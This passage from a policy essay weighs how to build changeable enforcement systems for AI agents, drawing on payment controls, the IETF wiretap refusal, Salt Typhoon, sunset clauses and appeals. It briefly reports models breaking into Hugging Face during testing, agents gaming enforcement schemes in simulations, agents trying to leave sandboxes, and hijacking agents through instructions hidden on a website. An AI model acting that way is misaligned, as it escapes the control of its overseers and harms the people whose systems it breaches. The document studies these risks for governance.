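The ruling still protects people without an Aadhaar number, who can open a bank account with other documents and send their children to school. Companies can use Aadhaar again but cannot require it. Parliament kept to the court's distinction between compulsory and voluntary use, though it greatly expanded voluntary use.

### Controlling AI agents through their money

In September 2025, Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, published *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* on Bank Underground, a blog for the Bank's staff. He was giving his own views, not the Bank's.

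Governments can slow the training of powerful models by controlling advanced chips, but this does less to restrain a model that people are already using. Denton argues that money makes an agent much more capable, because it can hire people, rent computers to run copies of itself or buy advertisements. Officials can also measure payments easily, and most payments pass through a few banks and networks that already block criminals under know-your-customer and sanctions rules. Citing Farrell and Newman's two effects, he suggests that cutting an agent off from these networks could serve as a "kill switch". He lists five possible rules:

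- Somebody would have to register every digital wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage the software connections that agents use more strictly.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on what they could buy, how often or for how much.
- Payment firms would flag unusual activity and refer it for review.
- Authorities would prepare in advance to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

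A wallet with a £40 limit would have stopped the agent that ordered 60 kettles, without anyone needing to understand why it placed the order. The proposal would also not affect agents that spend nothing, such as a magazine's price-checking bot, so in this respect it interferes less than a rule that every website must refuse unregistered agents.

Denton calls his approach "reversible unhobbling". The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean making a trained model more capable without much extra computing power, for instance by giving it tools. Under Denton's approach, authorities could give an agent access to money and later withdraw that access. They could also relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

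The controls might be hard to dismantle, even though withdrawing an agent's access would be easy. Once a register of agents' wallets existed, tax inspectors might want to see what the agents bought, and a government might want to block their donations to a banned organisation. Denton suggests that central banks, consumer regulators and standards bodies could share authority over the controls, or a new agency could take charge, but he leaves the choice open. He doesn't say on what grounds those in charge could suspend an agent or how its principal could appeal. Swift and Aadhaar give reason to settle these questions before the system has many users.

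He does suggest starting with measures that collect evidence about how agents use payments. This would cause less immediate harm than shutting agents out, but the measures may later be put to other uses. Officials began searching Swift's data about ten years before they excluded Iran's banks.

The proposal could also affect people who don't use agents. Denton wants a two-tiered system that restricts agents and leaves humans as free as before. But an agent that uses its principal's card looks to the bank like the principal. To find such agents, banks would have to examine ordinary customers' payments more closely. Banks might also refuse wallets to agents from small developers, a form of de-risking, because checking those agents would cost more than the banks earned from them.

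Denton admits that agents could use cryptocurrency to get around the controls. He expects this to matter little for now, since most suppliers and workers want ordinary money and agents would need an exchange to convert their cryptocurrency. The Tornado Cash case partly supports this. Its programs kept running throughout the sanctions, but many companies refused to handle money that had passed through them. Agents that traded only with other agents would need an exchange less.

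The controls wouldn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes either. Denton gives the example of a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation.

### What invited new uses and what limited them

Swift, the Social Security number and Aadhaar attracted new users because each already covered most of the people or banks that mattered to them. A tax office or sanctions committee had nearly complete coverage from the start, and somebody else had paid for the enrolment. The two identity numbers were especially useful because people gave the same number to everyone, which let organisations link their records about the same person.

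The August 2026 agent ID design avoids this weakness by giving each shop a different identifier. UIDAI introduced similar company-specific codes in 2018, but by then many companies had already stored people's original numbers. This is a good argument for building in such protection from the start, though the protection wouldn't stop a legislature from adding new grounds for opening the registry's own records.

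The weakest limits relied on self-restraint by the people they were supposed to bind. Swift's refusal to share data lasted until a government could compel it, and the disclaimer on Social Security cards restrained nobody. Courts protected people better, because a bank customer in India or a user of Tornado Cash could go to a judge independent of the agency concerned. That protection was slow and sometimes partial, and legislators could narrow it afterwards.

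Some of the firmest limits existed because officials lacked the technical means to go further. When Swift stopped keeping European messages in Virginia, the US Treasury had to negotiate for them. Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, even while it was on the sanctions list. Technical limits like these, and those in Anonymous Bot Authentication, also constrain a legislature that has a good reason to act.

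New uses were also much easier to add than to remove. The official history of the Social Security number records new uses in 26 years between 1943 and 2004, but cutbacks in only three. Congress could have expanded or restricted the number's use at any time, but the agencies that wanted to use it were better organised than the people who would have benefited from restrictions. An agent registry that is easy to revise could therefore mostly help those who want to extend it, unless the law that creates it makes uses harder to add than to remove.

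## Whether waiting would protect later ethical choice

Hadfield would build a registry before people agree on the rules for agents, whereas advocates of restraint would withhold enforcement power until people agree. Waiting protects later choices only if nobody else makes them first, and improves them only if people learn something during the delay. Internet engineers debated a similar question about wiretapping in 1999. They refused to build it into their standards, although American law already required telephone companies to support it. The refusal and the legal requirement had different results.

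### The engineers who refused to build wiretaps

An IETF working group was writing a standard for telephone switches whose parts communicate over a network. Traditional telephone companies were used to building in wiretaps, and some members asked whether the group should do the same. The IETF had never designed such a feature, so in October 1999 its leaders put the question to everyone in a message titled *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*. They also asked whether a refusal would simply leave the job to others, and whether the IETF could do it more securely.

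Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on wiretapping, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Very few argued strongly for wiretap features and many argued against them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands. In May 2000 the IETF announced in RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards (IETF, 2000).

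The IETF's reasons were mostly practical. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, while people use the same internet standards everywhere. Extra functions make a protocol more complicated, which tends to create more security flaws. A wiretap also has to work without alerting its target, so a system that contains one can guarantee privacy only while nobody is using the wiretap. The IETF concluded that a wiretap function makes a system less secure even when the function is idle. It added that people tend to use a tool for whatever it does well, regardless of what its designers intended.

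The IETF refused to design wiretapping into its protocols, but it took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its members disagreed and a protocol can't distinguish moral acts from immoral ones. People who disagree about values can therefore still agree not to build a particular capability. The refusal was narrow. The IETF kept working on internet telephony and encouraged anyone who built a wiretap to publish the design so that others could look for flaws. Engineers could similarly build agent IDs without building a central off-switch.

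The refusal didn't stop wiretapping. In October 2004 Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its own design for lawful interception. The IETF's steering group added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs belonged to individual manufacturers. *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005) names Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused, as one of the design's three authors. But the refusal left the IETF more freedom later. When it decided in 2014 to make mass monitoring harder, it had no official wiretap feature of its own to remove.

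### What followed from the American mandate

Congress had taken the opposite course in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to intercept a customer's calls and deliver them to legally authorized officials without the customer noticing. The police can't dictate a design under the act, and a company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the duty to broadband providers and many internet telephone services, as the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) recounts. The FCC did this by interpreting the act, so Congress did not have to vote on it.

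In September 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) puts the number at nine or more and reports that the hackers also got into the companies' systems for handling wiretap requests. That November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. SecureWorld (2024) notes that the stolen information could have revealed whom American counterintelligence was watching.

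Salt Typhoon only partly supports the IETF's warning. According to Fortune (2024), the FCC found that the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and officials told reporters they thought the group wanted wide access to Americans' information. The hackers would probably have broken in even if CALEA had never passed, but because of the act, the companies had wiretap systems for them to find once they were inside.

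CALEA also gave carriers security duties, and the FCC wrote rules to implement them but later changed its position on how far they extended. In January 2025 it ruled that carriers had to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception by anyone. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling in November, arguing that the act covered wiretaps in one part of a network and not the management of the whole. It preferred to rely on narrower rules and carriers' promises to fix flaws faster and share information. Commissioner Gomez (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the Salt Typhoon attack had revealed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies address such weaknesses. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would create only voluntary practices and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber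 rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

An escrow service that held the names of agents' principals would attract thieves in the same way, even if courts rarely opened its records. A legislature that required such a service should specify in the same law which systems the operator must secure, because companies might later dispute a vaguer duty.

### Questions that people may answer differently later

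There is also a moral argument for restraint. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out that the law did not always require businesses to serve customers of all races. Some of the pressure for that change came from people who defied the old rule, including black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters and asked for service. Software that locked them out would have prevented the protest.

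Opinion could also change on the moral standing of AI systems, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The essay leaves it to humans to decide which entities to welcome into their societies. If people later conclude that some agents have interests, they may see a system that can only track and punish agents as unjust.

An early enforcement system wouldn't necessarily prevent them from acting on that conclusion. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. It also observes that the law protects animals by imposing duties on humans. A legislature could protect agents the same way, for instance by forbidding companies to mistreat them, even if the registry gave agents no way to bring a claim.

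Some penalties, however, could not be corrected later. Suppose companies delete every agent whose registration is revoked, and a later generation decides that this was a serious wrong. Changing the rule would not bring the agents back. Freezing the agents instead of deleting them would let that generation decide whether to restore them.

Companies can already copy, alter and delete the agents they run without any registry, so the question of how to treat agents morally would remain even if enforcement systems were delayed. Someone who thinks agents may have interests has a reason to limit what an enforcement system can do to them, but also a reason to want some public rules soon.

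### What would happen during a delay

Agents are already causing harm, but delaying enforcement adds only the harm that enforcement would have prevented or repaired. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own while it was testing them, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. An agent that breaks into a computer system has no reason to identify itself first. A registry might help investigators find the company responsible for an attack, but better containment during testing would do more to prevent one.

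If governments wait, companies would also be free to build their own systems. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers what companies would build without prompting. He expects them to provide tools that help users control their agents, such as spending limits and undo functions, because people won't buy an agent they can't control. Companies also have good reasons to build tools that help agents deal with websites and each other, including IDs, reputation systems and ways to block malicious agents.

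He thinks companies have less incentive to build tools that protect everyone from large-scale failures. If many businesses used the same company's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker might hijack all of those agents by hiding one set of instructions on a supplier's website. Companies could detect such attacks earlier by pooling anonymised records of what their agents do, and "circuit breakers" could suspend some of the agents' activities in an emergency. But few customers choose an agent for its effect on the whole economy, and competitors may not want to share information. In finance, American regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the stock market crash of 1987, and Congress created a council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the crisis of 2008.

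Chan concludes that governments should mostly watch for problems and help agents prove official identities, since only governments can open their own ID systems for checking. He doubts that companies will always make their systems secure, treat all agents equally or let users move their records elsewhere, but he sees no evidence yet to justify much more intervention.

This is a reasonable argument about who should pay for infrastructure, but it weakens the case for waiting as a way to keep choices open. The tools that Chan expects companies to build first include those that can exclude an agent. Web Bot Auth was in use for more than a year before the IETF adopted it as a working draft. If governments wait, they will probably face private systems with many users and still lack the emergency tools that companies had little reason to build. Waiting would preserve more choice if private operators'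 power to exclude agents were also limited, but that would require a law.

### Norms that never settle

Waiting for agreement on values also assumes that people will eventually agree. Hadfield and colleagues argue that people continually remake norms through what they do, what they criticise and whom they refuse to deal with. Even a written law has effect only while police, judges and the public go along with it. Courts and legislatures tell everybody which acts to punish, and they have to be stable enough for people to plan but flexible enough to respond to new events and ideas.

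No set of instructions can cover every situation an agent will meet. One example is an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local politician urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. Another supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. Some communities would want the agent to stop buying from the second supplier, while others would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to the price and quality of the goods. The communities and their opinions will also change.

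Hadfield and colleagues would therefore let agents look up current norms instead of learning a fixed set. They propose "model specification institutions", which could use citizens' assemblies or juries to write standards and collect examples of acceptable conduct. An agent unsure about the politician's request could ask for a ruling before acting. Agent registries and certificates would record which agents complied, so others could avoid those that didn't. Such institutions could start work before people agreed on the norms, because their job would be to keep revising those norms.

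But the essay also calls for agents to help enforce these rulings by refusing to do business with people and companies that break the law. Millions of agents that followed one institution would enforce its mistakes as thoroughly as its good decisions. The essay describes ordinary people's refusal to carry out unlawful government orders as an important protection for democracy. It says that agents should learn to recognize when someone is breaking a norm to contest it, but lists this among the abilities that researchers still have to develop, so a system built now could not depend on it.

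*Law-Following AI* offers a simpler interim option, which is to have agents follow existing law. Older proposals for law-abiding machines relied on programming in a few fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so agents could keep track of changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. If a legislature amended a law, agents would change their behaviour without anyone rebuilding a registry. Existing law also has more legitimacy than values chosen by a company, because elected legislatures have approved it.

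O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is modest. They give priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than asking agents to obey every law perfectly, and they are unsure which laws should apply. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, because an official's AI "henchman" might carry out illegal orders that a human employee would refuse.

Existing law would settle many ordinary cases, such as the forged return receipts in the kettle fraud. It gives much less guidance on how many copies count as one agent or what an agent must disclose about its principal, two choices that a registry's designers can't avoid. It also contains whatever injustices legislators haven't yet corrected, so a law-following agent in a segregated town would have helped to enforce segregation.

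### What happened when agents tested the enforcers

A delay might still be worthwhile if engineers used it to find out which enforcement schemes work. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) compared five schemes in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In their simulations, AI agents competed to advertise products on social media, to give chatbot users the answers they preferred, or to catch fish from a shared lake. Each scheme could remove agents that broke the rules.

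Half the agents in each simulation were likely to misbehave. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt trained them on bad examples from unrelated subjects, such as insecure computer code. In three others, they gave them increasingly explicit instructions to behave badly. The three environments and four kinds of bad agent made 12 combinations, and they ran each one eight times.

Ye and Steinhardt adapted clear rules from Meta's and OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code on fishing, and nobody in the simulation disputed them. The simplest enforcement scheme still worked badly because agents, including some that nobody had trained or instructed to do so, exploited it for competitive advantage. When some agents were specially trained to behave badly, the scheme removed well-behaved agents about as fast as badly behaved ones in two of the three environments.

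Ye and Steinhardt scored each scheme on how well it removed offenders while sparing the innocent, where 1 is no better than chance. The simplest scheme scored below 1 in five of the 12 combinations and never came first. Each of the other four came first at least once. One came first in five combinations, with a top score of 6.83, but also had the lowest score of all, 0.72. The most robust scheme never scored below 1.77 and came first or second in 11 combinations.

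These results count against writing a single scheme into law early, because a designer doesn't know in advance what kind of bad agents will turn up. They also count against waiting for agreement on values and expecting enforcement to work afterwards, because the researchers discovered the schemes' weaknesses only by running them, even though the agents had agreed rules from the start. Simulations can provide some of that experience without exposing the public to a faulty system. But Ye and Steinhardt caution that their simulations were simplified, with agents that were either good or bad, and that a skilled attacker might target the AI models that check for violations.

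The most robust scheme requires websites to recognise returning agents, because it keeps a running record of each agent's reliability and penalises repeated misbehaviour more heavily. Websites can't keep such a record under Anonymous Bot Authentication, which prevents them from recognising a returning agent. A community that chose anonymity first might therefore be unable to adopt the scheme later. If it adopted the scheme first, it would come to depend on identifying agents.

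### Weighing delay against error

A simple calculation can show how these considerations affect each other. Suppose enforcement would prevent harm worth *D* a year, and waiting would take *T* years, so that waiting costs *D* × *T*. There is a chance *p* that a rule adopted today will turn out to be wrong, and a smaller chance *q* that a rule adopted after the delay will be. If the rule is wrong, people can pay a switching cost *S* to replace it or accept a loss *L* from keeping it. They choose whichever is cheaper, written as min(*S*, *L*). Building now is better than waiting when

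*D* × *T* > (*p* − *q*) × min(*S*, *L*).

In a hypothetical case, enforcement would prevent £2 million of harm a year, so waiting three years would cost £6 million. Today's rule has a 40% chance of being wrong, and keeping a wrong rule would cost £20 million. Waiting would remove all doubt about whether the rule is wrong.

| | Cheap to switch | Expensive to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost, *S* | £10 million | £25 million |
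| What people would do about a wrong rule | Replace it | Keep it and lose £20 million |
| Expected cost of error from building now | 0.4 × £10 million = £4 million | 0.4 × £20 million = £8 million |
| Cost of waiting | £6 million | £6 million |
| Better choice | Build now | Wait |

Building early and waiting are equally good when switching costs £15 million, so anything that makes the system cheaper to change strengthens the case for building early.

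The result also depends heavily on how much people would learn by waiting. If three years of debate reduced the chance of error from 40% to 20%, rather than to zero, the expected saving in the expensive case would be only £4 million. Building now would then be better, even though a wrong rule would never be worth replacing. Critics of early enforcement therefore need to show both that a bad decision would last and that waiting would lead to a better one.

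The formula leaves out what else would happen during the delay. Private systems would spread, and replacing them would have its own switching cost. The formula also omits the benefit of what people learn by running a system, and treats *S* as fixed when it usually grows with each new user. It assumes that people will replace a bad rule whenever that is cheaper, but a company that profits from the rule may be able to block the change. Like Liebowitz and Margolis's categories, the formula doesn't account for who bears the losses.

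*L* is the hardest number to estimate, because money is a poor measure of some losses. Nobody knows, for example, how to value a wrong done to an AI system whose moral standing is in doubt. If *L* were £200 million and switching cost at least as much, the expected cost of building now would be £80 million, and waiting three years would be much better. But this conclusion assumes that three years would be enough to find the right answer. If people were no closer to it by then, *p* and *q* would be equal, and the delay would have cost £6 million without any benefit.

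## Designing enforcement systems that can be changed

Building early is safer when mistaken rules are easy to replace. Supporters of the third position would therefore build enforcement infrastructure now, expect some of its rules to be wrong, and do extra work at the start so that people can replace those rules easily later.

### What makes a mistake cheap

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes Collingridge's test for whether a decision is easy to correct. A decision passes if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply.

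Suppose an agent registry's fraud rule wrongly excludes 100 small firms, each of which loses £50 a day. If the registry notices within ten days and fixes the rule in four more, the firms lose £70,000. If nobody notices for 200 days and the repair takes another 165, they lose £1,825,000. The losses differ only because the same mistake took longer to find and fix.

Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". When nobody could estimate it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list four warning signs he found in projects such as nuclear power stations, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A single national registry that relied on purpose-built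 equipment in every data centre would have all four. Several small registries running ordinary software would have few of them but cost more to run per agent.

Collingridge also wanted rival interest groups to share power over a technology and each have a veto. That would let privacy groups block a rule that agents must disclose their principals' names. But if the rule passed anyway, companies selling fraud scores based on those names could veto its repeal. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get real influence.

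### Designing for disagreement

Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) gave engineers similar advice in *Tussle in Cyberspace*. When David Clark led the design of the internet's protocols in the 1980s, most of the people involved wanted the same thing, but by 2002 they wanted different things. Music fans wanted to swap recordings and copyright owners wanted to stop them, while governments wanted to tap conversations that the speakers wanted to keep private. Clark and colleagues called these conflicts "tussles" and expected them never to end. They argued that a rigid design would break as each side worked around it, so engineers should let the outcome differ from place to place.

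Clark and colleagues recommended separating the functions that people fight over from those they don't, though they accepted that separate systems might be less efficient. For example, a domain name like kettles.com identifies a machine, but it can also be a trademark, so legal disputes about brands have complicated a system for finding computers. Similarly, if an agent ID also contained a reputation score and a spending limit, a dispute over how to calculate the score could hold up changes to the ID.

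They also opposed a single worldwide list of internet users and their trust ratings. They wanted a common framework in which people could identify themselves in different ways and choose which third parties to trust. They expected that people could still act anonymously, but that many others would refuse to deal with anyone who did. As one compromise, they suggested making it hard for anonymous users to hide that they were anonymous. Anonymous Bot Authentication comes close to this, since a website learns that its visitor is a vetted bot but not which one.

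People's own values can change too. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that researchers who helped engineers build values into technology had paid little attention to this. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, describe five kinds of change:

- A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in energy technology. People might similarly come to care about the interests of agents themselves.
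- A familiar value can become relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines after studies linked their noise to problems among people living nearby.
- Priorities can shift. Car designers first concentrated on drivers and passengers, then gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
- A value can change its meaning. People used to think of privacy mainly in terms of physical space, and now often think of it in terms of data.
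- People can turn the same value into different requirements. The European Union banned battery cages for hens, although concern for animal welfare was not new.

One proposal gives designers three ways to prepare for changes in values. They can make a system adaptable, so that people can alter it, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that the owner can also set by hand. They can also aim for value robustness by choosing a design that would be good enough under several sets of values.

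Suppose designers score three kinds of agent ID out of ten. An ID that names the principal scores 9 if preventing fraud matters most and 2 if privacy does. An anonymous ID scores 2 in the first case and 9 in the second. A pseudonymous ID with the name held in escrow scores 7 in both, so it has the highest average, 7 compared with 5.5 for the other two. But if the designers think people are 90% likely to keep putting fraud prevention first, the ID that names the principal has the highest expected score, 8.3. The method therefore still depends on a forecast of what people will value.

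Van Der Weij and colleagues also warn that making a system technically robust can make it less adaptable, because designers who want it to work in all conditions may remove the parts people could adjust. NIST's search for "durable" agent identity systems carries that risk.

### Keeping the rule apart from the machinery

Engineers have long advised keeping policy separate from mechanism. In a shop's checkout, the mechanism is the code that can refuse an agent, and the policy is the rule about when to refuse one. If a programmer writes "refuse any agent with more than 30 complaints" into the checkout software, changing the number requires updating the software at every shop. If the checkout instead queries a separate service about whether to accept the agent, the service's operator can change the rule for all the shops that use it at once.

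Clark and colleagues thought this advice was useful but too simple, because the mechanism limits which policies are possible. For example, no policy service could single out one bot under Anonymous Bot Authentication. A service also couldn't weigh a principal's reply to a complaint if the registry had nowhere to record the reply. Separation makes it easy to switch to another rule that the mechanism already supports, but does little for people who want a rule the mechanism doesn't support.

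In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each agent, tying it to at least one legal person, and attaching machine-readable legal instruments to it. Before an agent acted, software would evaluate the act under the legislation and court decisions then in force, so an amendment could take effect without anyone rebuilding the agents. They acknowledge open questions about how to govern the registry and list the drafting of the instruments among the system's limits. The link to a legal person would also be part of the mechanism, and therefore harder to change than an agent's duties.

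### Why unused options stop working

Protocol designers have two main ways to prepare for changes they can't foresee. One is an extension point, a place in a message where later designers can add new kinds of information. The other is version negotiation, as in TLS, which lets two programs pick a protocol version that both support.

Mechanisms for changing a system don't work reliably if people seldom use them. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Pauly (2021) conclude that unused mechanisms fail most often. For example, every internet packet starts with a version number, but engineers found they couldn't rely on it to introduce IPv6. On Ethernet networks, they had to mark IPv6 packets with a different label outside the packet itself. By contrast, people invent new email headers, the labelled lines at the top of a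 message, so often that every mail program regularly receives some it doesn't recognise and has to ignore them. Adding another therefore rarely causes trouble.

Engineers can imitate regular use. After old servers and middleboxes had held up TLS 1.3, the IETF published a technique called GREASE, which Benjamin (2020) describes in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*. It works as follows:

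1. The standard reserves some values that will never have a meaning.
2. A browser picks some of them at random and includes them in the list of features it offers a website.
3. A correctly written server ignores the values it doesn't know and chooses a real feature.
4. A faulty server rejects the connection, so its programmers find the mistake before many other people have copied it.

An agent registry could do the same by issuing test agents with invented categories of principal. A shop whose software crashed on "category 47" would have to repair it years before a legislature created a real new category. If even 3% of shops rejected unfamiliar categories, an agent visiting 50 randomly chosen shops would have about a 78% chance of being refused at least once.

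A shop can't ignore the question of who is answerable for an order in the way that a server can safely ignore a browser feature it doesn't understand. The registry's standard would therefore have to state what shops must do with an unknown category, such as accepting prepaid orders only. GREASE also finds only accidental faults. If a shop deliberately refuses agents without owners, only a law or a loss of trade would make it accept them.

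Thomson and Pauly add that the technique exercises only a small part of what a real change requires. It has revealed faults in TLS, but they don't think anyone has proved that it works in general. Fixing faults later is possible but difficult. Many servers in the domain name system mishandled an extension, so developers had made other software retry without it. In 2019 the operators of that software removed the workaround together on an agreed "flag day". The change took an enormous amount of coordination, and a few websites became unreachable for most people.

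### Several issuers, short credentials, fewer records

If many organisations can issue agent IDs, a principal who dislikes one issuer's rules can switch to another. Clark and colleagues cite email, in which users can choose their own mail servers, and argue that this choice disciplines providers. It works for agent IDs only if shops accept several issuers and an agent can keep its history when it switches. If the history didn't transfer, an agent with five years of honest trading would have to rebuild its reputation. Competition could also make issuers too lenient, the same danger that Hadfield's regulatory markets face.

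Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, reports that researchers found that 12 to 20% of the add-ons in public collections for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools were malicious. He doubts that filters can catch them all and proposes listing trustworthy software instead. He models this on a registry run by the Data Transfer Initiative, which he directs. Such a list excludes new developers until they are approved. If every service used the same list, one mistaken refusal could end a developer's business. With three lists, the developer could apply to the other two. Riley wants the infrastructure to be open and accountable, but doesn't say how a rejected developer could appeal.

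Short-lived credentials make rule changes spread quickly. If every agent ID expires after 24 hours, the issuer can apply a new rule at the next renewal, and no ID issued under the old rule is still valid a day later. Shops also don't have to check every time whether a credential has been revoked, because a bad agent's credential soon expires. Website certificates are getting shorter lives too. In 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to reduce the maximum in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

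The drawback is that an issuer can exclude an agent by doing nothing. A law that required a hearing before revocation would have to treat a refusal to renew as a revocation, or issuers could avoid the hearing by declining to renew. A technical failure at the issuer could also disable every agent it served within a day.

Limiting the data a registry collects and deleting it on schedule protects people against changes they would regret. New rules can close a database to the public, but copies already made will remain, as old WHOIS records show. India's Supreme Court made officials delete records of Aadhaar checks sooner. But deletion can also destroy evidence. A principal who wants to challenge a revocation needs the log that led to it, so the registry should keep that log until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over.

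### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. In theory this reverses the usual advantage of existing rules, because opponents can end a rule just by blocking its renewal.

Temporary laws and scheduled reviews have a mixed record. In November 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to expire after six months. Parliament renewed and replaced it repeatedly until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. In September 2020 the House of Commons spent 90 minutes on its first six-monthly review of the Coronavirus Act and voted 330 to 24 to keep it. Members could only accept or reject all the temporary powers together, so voting against one meant also voting against measures such as support for people who had lost income.

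The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, gives evidence on both sides. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress soon made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date on the power to demand business records, and renewed that power several times without much change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had been using it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse.

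The expiry date forced Congress to vote on the records power in 2015, but it had also forced votes in earlier years, when the public didn't know how officials were using the power. A sunset clause for an agent registry should therefore come with a requirement to publish how many agents the registry has revoked, on what grounds, and how many revocations reviewers later overturned. Legislators should also be able to vote on each power separately.

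### Appeals and compensation

An appeal can correct one mistaken decision, and a run of successful appeals can reveal a mistaken rule. In the first example, the registry took 200 days to notice its error. It might have found the error in a week if the excluded firms had known why they were excluded and where to object. American law requires credit bureaus, which keep records of people's debts, to investigate disputed entries, usually within 30 days, and to delete any they can't verify.

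Compensation repays what a firm lost while waiting for its appeal, which the appeal alone doesn't do, and it gives the registry a reason to avoid mistakes. Agent registries could copy a procedure from American federal courts. A judge who orders someone to stop doing something before a trial usually makes the party requesting the order put up money first, which pays the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A large shop that demanded an agent's immediate suspension could put up a similar deposit. Small shops might be unable to afford one, so a public fund would have to cover them.

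Compensation would also correct the imbalance that led banks to drop honest customers along with doubtful ones. A registry that has to pay for wrongful revocations, as well as for fraud by agents it should have stopped, has a reason to avoid both errors.

### One amendment in three designs

Suppose an agent loses access as soon as the enforcement system finds that it has broken a rule. After several mistaken revocations drive small firms out of business, a legislature decides that principals must be able to contest a revocation before it takes effect. They will have 14 days to object, and if they do, the agent keeps its access until an independent reviewer decides.

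How hard this is depends on where the original rule sits.

| | Fixed in a chip | In a protocol field that every party checks | In a replaceable policy service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must change | The chip's design and every server that contains it | The standard, and the software of registries, shops, payment firms and agents | The service's rules |
| Who must act | Chip makers and data centre operators | Everyone who reads the field | The operator of each service |
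| What happens if some don't | Old chips keep cutting agents off at once | Old software may refuse an agent whose status it doesn't recognise | That service's customers keep refusing agents at once |
| Likely time for the technical work | Years | Months or years | Days |

The nearest real example of hardware enforcement comes from NVIDIA, which launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. One part, OpenShell, denies an agent all access by default, then grants the permissions its task needs. It runs outside the agent's own process, so nothing the agent writes can alter the rules. Another part runs on separate hardware and, as Blycha and colleagues explain, can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. That hardware is the BlueField-4 processor, which NVIDIA has put into every computing and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform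 for data centres.

Hardware makes a rule permanent only if nobody can reprogram it, or if those able to reprogram it refuse. If engineers had fixed the response permanently in the circuits, adopting the legislature's amendment would require replacing the chips. NVIDIA hasn't done this with BlueField-4. WWT, a reseller, calls it a "programmable security processor" and explains that software sets its network policy. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes the hardware monitoring as optional. A data centre could therefore probably adopt the amendment by changing its software.

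The protocol field would need a third value. Suppose the field can now be "valid" or "revoked", and the legislature wants to add "contested" so that shops serve the agent but know about the dispute. Shops with old software might treat the new value as an error and turn the agent away, which the legislature wanted to prevent. The registry could avoid this without changing the protocol by leaving the field at "valid" until the reviewer decides, but shops would then not know to take precautions, such as delaying refunds to an agent accused of forging receipts.

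With a policy service, the operator changes one rule so that, when a complaint succeeds, the service notifies the principal, waits 14 days and, if the principal objects, waits for the reviewer. Shops still send the service the same query and act on the answer. If there are several services, the legislature has to make sure each one complies.

All three designs would also need things that engineers can't supply alone. Somebody has to appoint and pay reviewers, and the registry needs a way to reach principals, including those whose names are in escrow. Legislators have to decide what an accused agent may do in the meantime. The agent that took £2,100 with forged receipts could take another £29,400 by cheating a different shop out of the same amount every day for 14 days. A sensible law might let it keep trading but suspend its right to refunds, which would be possible only if the system had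 a sanction milder than revocation.

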